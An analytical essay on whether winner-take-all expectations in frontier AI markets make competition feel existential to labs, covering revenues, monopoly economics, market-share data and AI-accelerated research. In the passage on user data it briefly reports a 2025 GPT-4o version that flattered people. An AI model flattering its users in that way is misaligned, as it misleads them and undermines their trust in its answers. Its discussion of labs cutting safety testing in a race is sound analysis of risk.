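# Whether winner-take-all expectations make AI market competition feel existential to firms

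## What would it mean for competition to be existential for a company?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the current best level of ability. About ten exist, almost all of them American or Chinese, and they compete for customers, researchers, computing power and investment. Many people who build or study frontier AI think that this competition, unlike ordinary commercial competition, can have only one winner and that a company that falls behind has no future. They often call such competition "existential".

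Whether competition feels existential to companies matters for safety because fear of destruction can distort judgement. A government that expects defeat to mean conquest may accept dangers it would otherwise refuse, which is much of the reason people worry about military races in AI. A firm that loses a market usually loses only money, so commercial races seem less dangerous. But a commercial race could be as dangerous as a military one, even without a war or a hostile government, if the people who run a frontier lab feel that its survival depends on coming first.

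### The companies

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are stand-alone labs that depend on AI revenue and investors' money. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, while Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. (The two count sales through partners differently, so their revenue figures are not exactly comparable.) Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. According to Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war*, Google's existing business lets it invest upward of $180 billion in 2026 without the constant fundraising its rivals need. Elon Musk's lab xAI falls somewhere in between, because his rocket company SpaceX bought it in early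 2026. In EMARKETER's *IPOs test investor appetite for unprofitable AI giants* (2026), analyst Jacob Bourne calls the move double-edged because xAI can now draw on SpaceX's resources, but SpaceX makes no profit either. China has a similar division, with Moonshot AI, Zhipu and DeepSeek specialising in models while Alibaba and Tencent also have large older businesses.

Who leads depends on the measure. On 27 October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's best model 58 points on its combined index, OpenAI's 57, Google's 50 and Moonshot's 46, and six models each came top in at least one of the nine component tests. In the week of 16 to 22 November, users voting blind on the website Arena put Google's models in the top three places, Meta's in fourth and Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 in seventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly chart from the Chinese technology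 site IT之家. The reputation for leading also shifts quickly, passing from OpenAI to Google to Anthropic between one autumn and the following spring, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026).

Competition can be existential for a company only if there is some point after which the rankings stop changing, or after which a company that is behind can no longer afford to compete. Leading a chart for one month doesn't make a company the winner, because the company ranked second in November may rank first in February.

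### How the prizes divide

In a winner-take-all contest, the winner gets nearly the whole prize and the runner-up gets almost nothing. In a winner-take-most contest, the leader gets the largest share, but runners-up still earn enough to continue. Writers on AI do not always distinguish the two. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI dangers, liken AI development to a "winner-take-all" contest in which whoever first achieves key capabilities captures "disproportionate rewards", which they list as market share, access to talent and data, and the power to set industry standards. Rewards can also be disproportionate in a winner-take-most contest, where a leader might hold two thirds of the market while a rival with the remaining third may be doing fine.

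The difference shows up in how hard a company will strain for a slightly better chance of winning. Let W be the prize for coming first, L the prize for not coming first, and p the company's chance of coming first. On average it can expect

pW + (1 − p)L = L + p(W − L).

The prize gap, W − L, is the difference between what a company gets if it comes first and what it gets if it does not. Raising the company's chance of winning by one percentage point adds a hundredth of that gap to its expected payoff. If the prizes are 60 and 40, the gap is 20 and the extra point is worth 0.2. If the prizes are 100 and 0, the gap is 100 and the extra point is worth 1, five times as much.

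The two contests can be otherwise identical. Both offer prizes totaling 100, and a company with an even chance of winning can expect 50 in either. But in the contest with the larger gap between the prizes for winning and losing, its managers have reason to accept up to five times as much expense, overwork and corner-cutting for the same small improvement in their odds.

But a wide gap alone does not make a contest existential. With prizes of 1,000 and 900, the gap is again 100 and an extra point is again worth 1, but the loser still gets 900. A company survives if L and its other income cover what it owes. In the milder contest, with prizes of 60 and 40, second place ruins a company with bills of 45, though a thriftier company could live comfortably on 40. In the harsh contest, with prizes of 100 and 0, a company that also earns 200 a year from selling advertisements can come last and stay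 in business.

Winner-take-all prizes are neither necessary nor sufficient for losing to put a company out of business. As important as the market's structure are the company's debts and its other income, and OpenAI and Google differ greatly in both.

### Three things "existential" can mean

Corporate death is the end of a company as an independent actor, through insolvency, forced sale or closure. Insolvency is the plainest case, and the stand-alone labs have large spending commitments. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports, in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, that Anthropic said in a filing of 2 November 2026 that it expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, with about $448 billion of these commitments falling before the end of 2030. Its customers mostly pay by use, and many have signed no long contract. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would bring in about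 $288 billion over the seventeen quarters from the end of September 2026 to the end of 2030. It therefore has to keep growing, or keep raising money, to honour what it has already planned.

That is a danger for later years. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow in the first half of the year. Anthropic then raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The net loss of $23.3 billion that Rubio-Licht reports for the third quarter probably comes mostly from an accounting effect, the rising value of notes that convert into shares. Mowshowitz traces an earlier loss of about $80 billion to the same effect. Rubio-Licht attributes the third-quarter loss largely to computing costs, but those would already count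 towards the operating loss, which was only $567 million.

OpenAI is the more financially exposed of the two, since its adjusted operating loss exceeds its revenue. Its best model was only one point behind Anthropic's on the October index, while Google, seven points behind OpenAI, easily covered its costs. A lab's risk of bankruptcy is separate from its technical position, so it could run out of money while holding the technical lead.

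Financial strain can also change what a company does long before it threatens the company's survival. In February 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT, a move its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called a "last resort" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). The episode shows a company giving up a limit it had set for itself when it needed income. Advertising is far from catastrophic, though, and the episode proves little about safety.

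A company can also survive but become irrelevant, meaning that its models no longer compete with the best and nobody plans around them. For Google or Meta, this is the more likely form of defeat, at least at first. Google also has to worry that people who get their answers from a chatbot click on fewer advertisements, so losing the AI race might shrink the business that funds its AI work. Irrelevance could then lead to something worse, but this would take years, leaving time to change course.

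xAI is a borderline case. It is no longer an independent company, and Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) describes its new parent as a space company with an AI business attached. But a sale between two firms under the same founder hardly counts as forced, and the lab's work continued. If this is corporate death, it is a mild one.

The founders of some frontier labs have a mission beyond making money, and they could regard the company as a failure even if its shareholders were delighted with it. Anthropic has written such a mission into its legal form. Its public benefit purpose, as stated in its application to sell shares, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law requires the company to balance that purpose against its stockholders' financial interests and the interests of the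 people its conduct affects.

It is hard to predict whether a mission will make a company compete more or less intensely. Founders who believe they are the most careful developers may see a rival's victory as a disaster for everyone and race harder than any investor would ask them to. Founders who care about the outcome, and not about who brings it about, could accept second place behind a careful rival, slow down, or close the company. A company might also stay solvent by dropping the purpose its founders created it for, in which case it would not have survived as far as its mission is concerned.

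Two other uses of the word "existential" cause confusion. Journalists sometimes call a question existential when they mean that it is pressing. In writing on AI safety, an existential risk is a threat to humanity, which Grey and Segerie define as one from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Anthropic uses the word this way when it warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The end of Anthropic and the end of humanity are different events, and they belong in the same discussion only because fear of the first might make the second more likely.

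### From the market to the danger

The claim that competition feels existential to AI companies, and that this is dangerous, has four links:

1. The leader takes all, or so nearly all that the rest does not count.
2. The people who run the companies believe this.
3. Losing would end a company that lost.
4. Fear of that end makes companies accept more danger than they otherwise would.

"Danger" here mainly means the risk that one developer causes a catastrophe that harms all developers and everyone else. Anthropic tells investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. A company can lose only what it has, and the damage might be far greater.

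Companies act on what they expect, so a belief that the market is winner-take-all can be widespread, and can lead to real extra risk-taking, even if the market has room for three or four firms. Evidence that several AI companies are prospering side by side therefore doesn't rule out either the belief or the risk-taking.

Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that two labs have an even chance of winning and the true prizes are 60 and 40. One of them can take a shortcut that costs it 5 and raises its chance by ten percentage points. With a gap of 20 between the prizes, the ten points are worth only 2, so sensible managers decline. If they believe the prizes are 100 and 0, however, the ten points seem to be worth 10, the shortcut seems to bring a net gain of 5, and they take it. If the rival's managers believe the same, they take it too, the odds return to even, and both labs are 5 worse off.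 Grey and Segerie describe this outcome for safety work, where each company cuts its testing to keep up with the others, all of them end up with less testing than they would have preferred, and their relative positions hardly change.

Investors' beliefs can also help make losing fatal. Scott Bickley, an adviser at the research firm Info-Tech, told Rubio-Licht that labs that cannot improve at least two of three things (their prices, their running costs and the useful life of their equipment) will need "continued outside funding to stay in the game". If investors came to think that only the leader would earn a return, they could stop lending to the lab in second place, and it could fail even though its customers were content and its market share would have supported it. An outsider would see this as proof that the market had room for only one company. However, the labs and their suppliers finance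 one another so heavily that, as Axios notes, even fierce rivals depend on each other's survival. A lab's collapse might take customers and credit away from the company that had just beaten it.

Expecting a single winner can make managers at one company fear for its survival but not managers at another. Google's managers could be convinced that the leader will take the entire AI market and still not expect Google to close if it loses. OpenAI's managers could expect several winners and still fear for the company because of its financial losses.

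Whether fear makes a company dangerous also depends on the constraints in its industry. Drug companies compete intensely and under great time pressure, but they seldom race to the bottom on safety. Grey and Segerie credit regulators who demand extensive testing before a drug reaches the market, heavy liability, and doctors' and patients' preference for medicines that have proved safe. In September 2025 they judged that AI had few such constraints. If they are right about the drug industry, a frightened AI company becomes more dangerous mainly where it can profit from a shortcut before facing consequences for the risk.

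## Do scale, data and network effects give one company the whole market?

The belief that one AI company will take the whole market draws on ordinary economics. Few towns have two competing water networks, because a second set of pipes would cost far more than it was worth. A social network is of little use to someone whose friends all joined another. AI resembles both businesses in some ways, and economists and lawyers have disagreed since 2023 about how much.

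### Why one company might supply everyone

An AI company has to train a model before it can sell anything. Training, the long computation that gives the model its abilities, is expensive, but answering a question with the finished model is cheap. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) cites an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, while Altman put the computing cost of a ChatGPT conversation at a few cents. A company with twice as many customers spreads the same training cost over twice as many answers, so it can charge less than a smaller rival and still cover its costs.

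Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. Write C(Q) for the cost of supplying a quantity Q. The condition is that, for any split of the output between two firms,

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2).

Suppose a company must spend $1 billion a year to train a new model, plus $1 for each batch of answers, and customers want 5 billion batches a year. One company can supply them all for $6 billion, or $1.20 a batch. Two companies that split the market evenly spend $3.5 billion each, for a total of $7 billion, or $1.40 a batch. The extra $1 billion pays for a second model that does the same work as the first.

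The two companies are worse off if customers regard their models as interchangeable. Each can then win the other's customers by charging slightly less, so they undercut each other until the price falls to $1, the cost of one more batch. Economists call this Bertrand competition. At $1, neither company recovers any of its training bill, so each loses a billion dollars a year until one gives up and the survivor can raise its prices again.

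Costs also fall when the same model can do different kinds of work, such as planning a holiday and finding errors in computer code. This effect is known as economies of scope. If a model costs $1 billion to build and $50 million to adapt to each line of work, a company that serves both programmers and hospitals spends $1.1 billion, while two specialists that each build their own model spend $2.1 billion in total. A lab that has won one market can therefore enter the next for less than a new entrant. Vipra and Korinek thought that, in the extreme case, the labs might be competing for the entire economy.

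A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable or improves in quality as more people use it. In AI, the usual explanation is a loop in which a company trains its model on users' conversations and the improved model attracts more users. Vipra and Korinek included this loop but thought it minor compared with the cost structure. They put more weight on scarce inputs. Companies that started early had already secured data and computing power, and a newcomer would probably have to offer higher pay to hire researchers away from them.

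A leaked memo by a Google engineer claimed in May 2023 that neither Google nor OpenAI had any lasting protection against free models. Vipra and Korinek disagreed, at least about the best models. They expected one or a few producers at the frontier and lively competition among weaker models, so even in this early version of the argument, they did not predict that one company would take the whole market.

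### Sixteen labs pass GPT-4

The market soon changed so much that Korinek and Vipra rewrote their paper. *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) reports that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft together took 69 percent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, while Google took 7 percent. By November 2024, sixteen labs had models better than the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons by users, OpenAI's best model was expected to beat Google's about 55 percent of the time and fourth-placed Anthropic's about 58 percent. xAI had reached the top three within seventeen months of its founding. Many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models, which is close to the Bertrand case.

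Korinek and Vipra still considered monopoly a risk. The online platforms of the early 2000s also competed fiercely and lost heavily for years, until one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Companies accepted the losses because each hoped to be a survivor. Fierce competition among AI companies therefore doesn't rule out a later monopoly, and may even lead to one.

Korinek and Vipra worried most about the training bill. Spending on computation for leading models had roughly tripled every year for fifteen years, and if the bill triples while the market stays the same size, the market can support fewer companies. They suggested that this realisation played an important part in the 2024 deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google absorbed much of three smaller AI firms, Inflection, Adept and Character.ai. In the example above, raising the training bill to $3 billion widens the cost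 gap between one supplier and two from 20 cents a batch to 60. But if customers also want three times as many batches, the gap returns to 20 cents. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether investment or expected profits would grow faster.

### The case against a natural monopoly

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib reject the comparison with railways and social networks. They first compare the cost of training with the size of the market, setting a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 against perhaps $5 billion for answering ChatGPT's users and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for OpenAI in 2025. If customers in their example wanted 50 billion batches instead of 5 billion, one company would spend $51 billion and two would spend $52 billion. One company could still serve the market for less than two,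 which is the condition for a natural monopoly, but a second company could survive if some customers liked its product even 2 percent better.

But a single training run is only part of the cost of staying at the frontier. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, publishes an annual report on business spending. Its *2026* (2026) reports that the industry earned $1.70 in 2026 for every dollar it spent on developing models. Development therefore took about 59 cents of each dollar of revenue, before the cost of running the models. That is a far heavier fixed cost than Goldstein and Salib's figures imply, though it is partly the labs' choice. If a bigger market leads every lab to train a bigger model, growth in demand never makes training costs small relative to revenue.

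Goldstein and Salib also compare AI to a ping-pong ball factory. Once the factory reaches capacity, a second company may be able to build another as cheaply as the first company could. The comparison fits computer chips better than it fits models. A lab that runs out of computing power must buy more, and may lose customers while it waits, but it doesn't have to train its model again. A new rival has to pay for both the computing power to serve customers and the training of a model.

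Goldstein and Salib's best argument concerns fast followers, companies that match the leader's results some months later at much lower cost. Many of these release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Goldstein and Salib put the followers about six months behind the leaders and give two reasons to expect them to keep up. The first is that better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality every eight months. They write that railways would not have been much of a monopoly either if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century. The second is that quality improves slowly with computation, following a power law. Suppose a model's error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation used to train it. Halving the error then takes about a million times as much computation, and a rival with a tenth of the leader's computation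 has an error only 12 percent higher.

Goldstein and Salib's main example is V3, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in late 2024. It was much better than GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train, about a twentieth of GPT-4's training cost. Critics objected that the figure left out the research behind the training run. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's run for about $5 million. But V3 came about 21 months after GPT-4, so the comparison is weak evidence of what it costs to build a model six months behind the leader.

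The trends suggest that staying close behind the leader is expensive. If spending on leading models triples every year and better methods halve the cost of a given result every eight months, matching the frontier of six months ago costs roughly a third of what the leader spends now. Matching the frontier of a year ago costs roughly a ninth. To stay the same distance behind, a follower must also triple its spending every year. Copying published methods or training on answers from the leader's model could make following cheaper, but a third of several billion dollars would still keep most companies out.

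It is hard to say how far behind the open models are now. Goldstein and Salib cite a magazine article from November 2024 for the claim that they match the frontier of six months earlier, and that article is old for this industry. In the October 2026 index from Artificial Analysis, Moonshot, which has released earlier models with open weights, was four points behind Google and twelve behind Anthropic. Points on an index don't convert neatly into months. A lag of several months is plausible, but it could easily be longer for some kinds of work.

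### What a six-month lead is worth

A six-month lead matters little if customers are content with the best model from six months earlier, but if they insist on the best one available, the lead is worth whatever the leader can earn in that time. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, which implies about $28 billion for the two quarters combined. That is many times the cost of any training run that Goldstein and Salib mention.

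Business customers seem to pay mainly for the best models. Menlo Ventures found that open models' share of usage rose from 11 to 19 percent in a year, while their share of spending stayed at 4 percent. If both percentages describe the same customers, closed models cost more than five times as much per unit of work, and customers still used them for about four-fifths of their work. The true difference in cost is probably somewhat smaller, because a company that runs an open model on its own machines pays for hardware and electricity instead.

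Spending data from Ramp, which issues corporate cards to American businesses, support the same conclusion. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026) reports that the top models of Anthropic and OpenAI took 69.5 percent of spending in October, slightly more than in September.

Goldstein and Salib say that a leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open model can yet do. This is true, but most of the money is in those tasks. A company that had the best model every year could charge a premium indefinitely while its followers copied what it had sold the year before. Competition from other companies at the frontier prevents this, and the followers contribute much less to that competition than Goldstein and Salib suggest.

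### Does user data still matter?

Goldstein and Salib are more persuasive about data. Until late 2024, labs improved their models mainly by training them on more human writing. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to the right ones. Progress depends on how many good problems and realistic practice environments engineers can build, and ordinary users' conversations contribute little. Too much training on users' approval can even do harm, as Goldstein and Salib illustrate with OpenAI's trouble in 2025 over a version of GPT-4o that flattered people.

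The industry's history suggests that scale and data don't guarantee a lasting lead. In 2017, Google had invented the design behind today's language models and had more money and computing power than any startup, yet OpenAI and Anthropic later overtook it. By early 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million users. If having more users led to much better models, OpenAI should have been pulling away from everyone by then. Instead, Anthropic, which had concentrated on business customers, caught up with it. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans that helps explain this. If each additional piece of data improves a model less than the one before, learning from data can favour the company that is behind.

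But practice environments cost money to build, and a company pays for them once, however many customers it has. Reinforcement learning therefore weakens the argument from network effects while strengthening the argument from fixed costs. Customers' data may become valuable again as AI takes on work that is hard to simulate. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model that learns an electrician's trade by watching through a camera and telling a person what to do. They doubt that this would favour the company with the most customers, since any lab could pay people to take part.

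### How hard is it to leave?

A company can also keep its customers without having the best model if switching is troublesome enough. Chatbots now remember earlier conversations and adapt to the person using them. Businesses connect their files, software and procedures to agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A customer who switches has to rebuild all this. Korinek and Vipra listed user inertia among the forces that could tip the market towards one company even before agents were common.

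Switching costs work differently from network effects, though. An assistant's record of one person's habits improves the product only for that person. This helps a company keep its customers, but it gives a rival's customers no reason to move, because their records are with the rival. High switching costs would therefore tend to preserve whatever division of the market existed when they took hold. The result would be close to monopoly if one company had nearly all the customers at that point, but if three companies had large shares, all three would be safer.

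Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey of companies that use agents. OpenAI's tools for building agents were the main platform for 52 of the 75 companies that had them, compared with 17 of 45 for Anthropic's. Companies that build on a platform have more to lose by leaving it than companies that only try it, so OpenAI may be gaining customers who are less likely to leave than Anthropic's. But a survey taken at one moment can't show how many would leave for a better offer. The argument from memory and personalisation is also plausible, but even less data supports it.

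Many businesses avoid depending on one supplier by paying several. In October 2026, 56.8 percent of the businesses in Kharazian's data paid for AI, with 44.8 percent paying Anthropic and 40.6 percent paying OpenAI. At least 28.6 percent must therefore have paid both, which is nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers. Some of them probably use one company's models for programming and the other's for office work, which would make the two less interchangeable than the overlap suggests. Still, a business with accounts at both can move work between them quite easily. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) similarly concluded from Ramp's summer figures that businesses readily change models according to performance, price and restrictions on data.

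Market share is a poor measure of customer loyalty while the market grows this fast, because a company can lose share without losing customers. Menlo Ventures estimates that Google's share of business spending on API access, the pay-by-use connection between a customer's software and a model, fell from 21 to 9 percent in a year. But total business spending on AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion over the same period, and if API spending grew at the same rate, Google's API revenue more than doubled. Switching costs will matter more when growth slows, and in October the AI spending that Ramp tracks rose by only 1.65 percent.

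### The record in 2025 and 2026

The company widely seen as the AI leader changed twice between late 2025 and the spring of 2026, but executives at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic increasingly describe the race at the frontier as neck and neck, Axios reports. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sees "a big gap" between the few leading labs and the rest.

Anthropic also overtook OpenAI in revenue and valuation. In October 2024 OpenAI was worth $157 billion, far more than any other stand-alone lab. In March 2026, according to a news report that Goldstein and Salib cite, OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $25 billion a year and Anthropic was narrowing the gap. By June, Fortune (2026) was describing Anthropic as worth nearly $1 trillion, compared with $852 billion for OpenAI at its last valuation. In the third quarter Anthropic's revenue was well ahead of OpenAI's. Axios' *Anthropic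 IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gave Anthropic "pole position" but warned that the lead could be fleeting.

*OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) described a shift back towards OpenAI among American companies in August. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter because customers disliked several of its models while OpenAI's were impressive. If so, a few months of disappointing models were enough to weaken Anthropic's lead, even though its revenue was still growing quickly.

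| What the figure measures | Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of business API spending | 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% | Menlo Ventures |
| Share of business API spending | 2026 | 31% | 55% | 9% | Menlo Ventures |
| Ramp businesses that pay the company | May 2026 | 39% | 41% | – | Begeek |
| Ramp businesses that pay the company | October 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% | – | Kharazian |
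| Companies that name it as their main agent platform | August 2026 | 33% | 11% | 24% | Marshall |

Some of the disagreement between the rows comes from the sources. Menlo Ventures has a financial interest in Anthropic, Ramp sees only its own customers, and Marshall's percentages rest on 162 companies. The companies also have different strengths. Anthropic leads in API spending, OpenAI has the most popular chatbot and the most widely adopted agent platform, and Google can put its models into products that billions of people already use. Goldstein and Salib expect such differences to keep several companies in business, because customers who want different things will not all choose the same supplier.

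API spending is the best evidence for a winner-take-all market. Anthropic and OpenAI together had 67 percent of it in 2025 and 86 percent in 2026. Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and 5,000 for two equal firms. On Menlo Ventures' figures, this total rose from about 2,800 to about 4,100, roughly equivalent to going from three and a half equal firms to two and a half. Another year of the same trend would leave very little for other firms.

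Programming, the largest use of AI in business, is also concentrated. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that two companies have 70 percent of that market and that one of them is far ahead. Yet the rest of the market is growing too. According to Menlo Ventures, spending on the labs' own coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while spending on other coding products almost tripled to $10 billion. The newcomers' success in programming has not extended to every other kind of software, as economies of scope might suggest it would. Established software companies receive 91 percent of AI spending in information technology and 68 percent in human resources, and their shares are growing.

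Prices have fallen steeply. Companies charge for text by the million tokens, which are short pieces of words. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model and $1.25 for GPT-5, the more capable model that replaced it in August 2025. In Kharazian's data, the average price per million tokens fell by 21 percent in one month in autumn 2026. Customers switching to cheaper models is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the top models' share of spending rose slightly in October.

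A company with no serious rivals would have little reason to cut prices like this. Still, Anthropic seems to have some power over its prices. It refused to give generous discounts to customers who had used up the tokens they had bought, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*. OpenAI responded by offering more flexible terms, which limits that power.

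New competitors are still arriving. The share of Ramp's businesses that pay SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3 percent, and Kharazian expects a three-way race that will force prices down further. In his data, 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Those buyers are mostly technology and finance companies, which have good reason to compare suppliers and the skill to do it.

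AI labs can fear falling prices as much as a successful rival. The technology executive Matt Rogers calls the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). He is describing a market in which no company wins much, which is nearly the opposite of winner-take-all.

### Four possible markets

In *Who Wins AI?* (2026), Maximilian Gahntz, a policy adviser and a fellow at Mozilla, describes four scenarios that differ in how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one.

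| | Cheap to enter | Expensive to enter |
|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | Generic AI: many companies catch up, and models sell like medicines whose patents have run out | Brent Crude AI: models sell like oil, and only very large companies can afford to produce them |
| **Models differ** | Specialized Frontiers: companies lead in separate niches, helped by data and close ties to an industry | Big AI: each generation needs more money, data and computing power, and a few giants stay ahead |

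None of the four scenarios has a single winner. Even in Big AI, the scenario most favorable to the frontier labs, Gahntz expects an oligopoly in which a few companies share the profits. Big AI is also the only scenario that would justify what investors have paid for the labs. In Brent Crude AI, a lab could fail to cover its spending commitments even if no competitor had beaten it.

The market of late 2026 lies between Big AI and Brent Crude AI. Entry at the frontier is very expensive, which for now counts against the two scenarios in which entry is cheap. The top models differ enough from open ones that customers pay much more for them, as in Big AI. But businesses also buy from two labs at once and prices fall quickly, as in Brent Crude AI, because the top models are similar enough to one another. The market also slightly resembles Specialized Frontiers, since no lab leads in everything.

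The AI market has not been winner-take-all so far. Behind the frontier, capable models cost little or nothing, and companies compete as they would in a commodity market. The frontier is best described as winner-take-most, though the winner keeps changing. This could change if training costs outgrow the market, if customers become tied to one company's agents, or if a lab's own AI speeds up its research more than rivals can match.

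For now, the second-place company still has a lot to lose. In Menlo Ventures' figures for API spending, the leader has 55 percent, the second company 31 percent and the third 9 percent. A company that fell from first to second would lose 24 percentage points of the market, and one that fell from second to third would lose 22. The second-place lab therefore has almost as much reason to defend its position as to try for first.

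## Could AI that improves AI make a small lead permanent?

The lead at the frontier has kept changing hands partly because a lab that falls behind can still do research about as fast as the lab ahead of it. That would stop being true if AI models did much of the research, because the lab with the best model could then do research faster than its rivals. Each better model would also speed up the research on the next one, a process called recursive self-improvement. The possibility of this process is the best argument for expecting a single winner in a market that has so far had several.

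### From six months to five years

Suppose a lab finishes a new model and uses it internally for research. The model writes code, runs experiments and analyses the results, so the next model takes four months to build instead of eight. That model is even better at research, and the one after it takes two months. A rival with an older model still needs eight months for each step.

Now suppose the leader is six months ahead when it builds a model that lets it progress ten times faster, and the follower continues at the old pace until it builds an equivalent model. The table measures progress relative to the leader's new model, in months of work at the old pace.

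| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 3 | 30 | −3 | 33 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 12 | 120 | 60 | 60 |

If AI makes progress ten times faster, a six-month lead grows to the equivalent of five years of progress at the old pace. The gap stops growing once the follower speeds up too.

If both labs follow the same path, though, the follower reaches each level of ability six months after the leader. Faster progress widens the gap in ability but doesn't lengthen the delay. If progress later slows for both labs, the gap shrinks again.

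Recursive self-improvement alone therefore doesn't make a lead permanent. For a time, the leader's models are far better than anyone else's, but the follower still reaches the same level six months later unless the leader uses that time to block it.

### What shutting a rival out would require

The leader would have to do most of the following before the follower caught up:

- turn its research advantage into products that are much better or cheaper, quickly enough for customers to notice;
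- take so many customers or investors from the follower that it can't pay for its next model;
- secure computing power that the follower needs;
- keep its methods secret and its best models out of the follower's reach;
- do this to every serious rival, and not only to the nearest one.

Customers could switch labs quickly, since many businesses already pay two. Losing them would hurt OpenAI badly, but Google could keep funding research from its advertising revenue.

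Computing power would be hard to corner in six months. Anthropic already struggles to get enough for itself, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost considerably more than its long-term ones. It has also committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud service, and it would struggle to deny Google computing power while renting so much from it.

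A lab that keeps its best model to itself gives up sales that would pay for more chips, but selling the model gives rivals a chance to study it. A leader might also hack its rivals or persuade a government to stop them, but that would take powers well beyond those of an ordinary market leader.

### Anthropic's forecast of 2023

TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic had predicted, in a pitch prepared for investors, that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

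The forecast looks poor so far if "anyone" included established rivals. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index of ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the index in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, and closer to the frontier than Google had been since February. Google had fallen behind during the period that Anthropic expected to be decisive, then closed most of the gap within months.

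The forecast holds up better if Anthropic meant it to apply only to newcomers. The companies at the top of the rankings in late 2026 were all at work by the end of 2023. But the cost of training explains this at least as well as self-improving AI does. It is also too early to judge the forecast conclusively, because it concerns the cycles after 2025 and 2026, which have barely begun.

### How much faster is the research?

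Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because a line count measures quantity and not quality.

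In March, Anthropic had also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's best model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a stricter standard, under which Anthropic would have to be just as happy with no AI but with technical staff who could work four times as fast. Redwood, an AI safety research organization, thought it very unlikely that the models helped that much.

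Claude does best on research where somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so Claude is unlikely to speed up a real training run as much.

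Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

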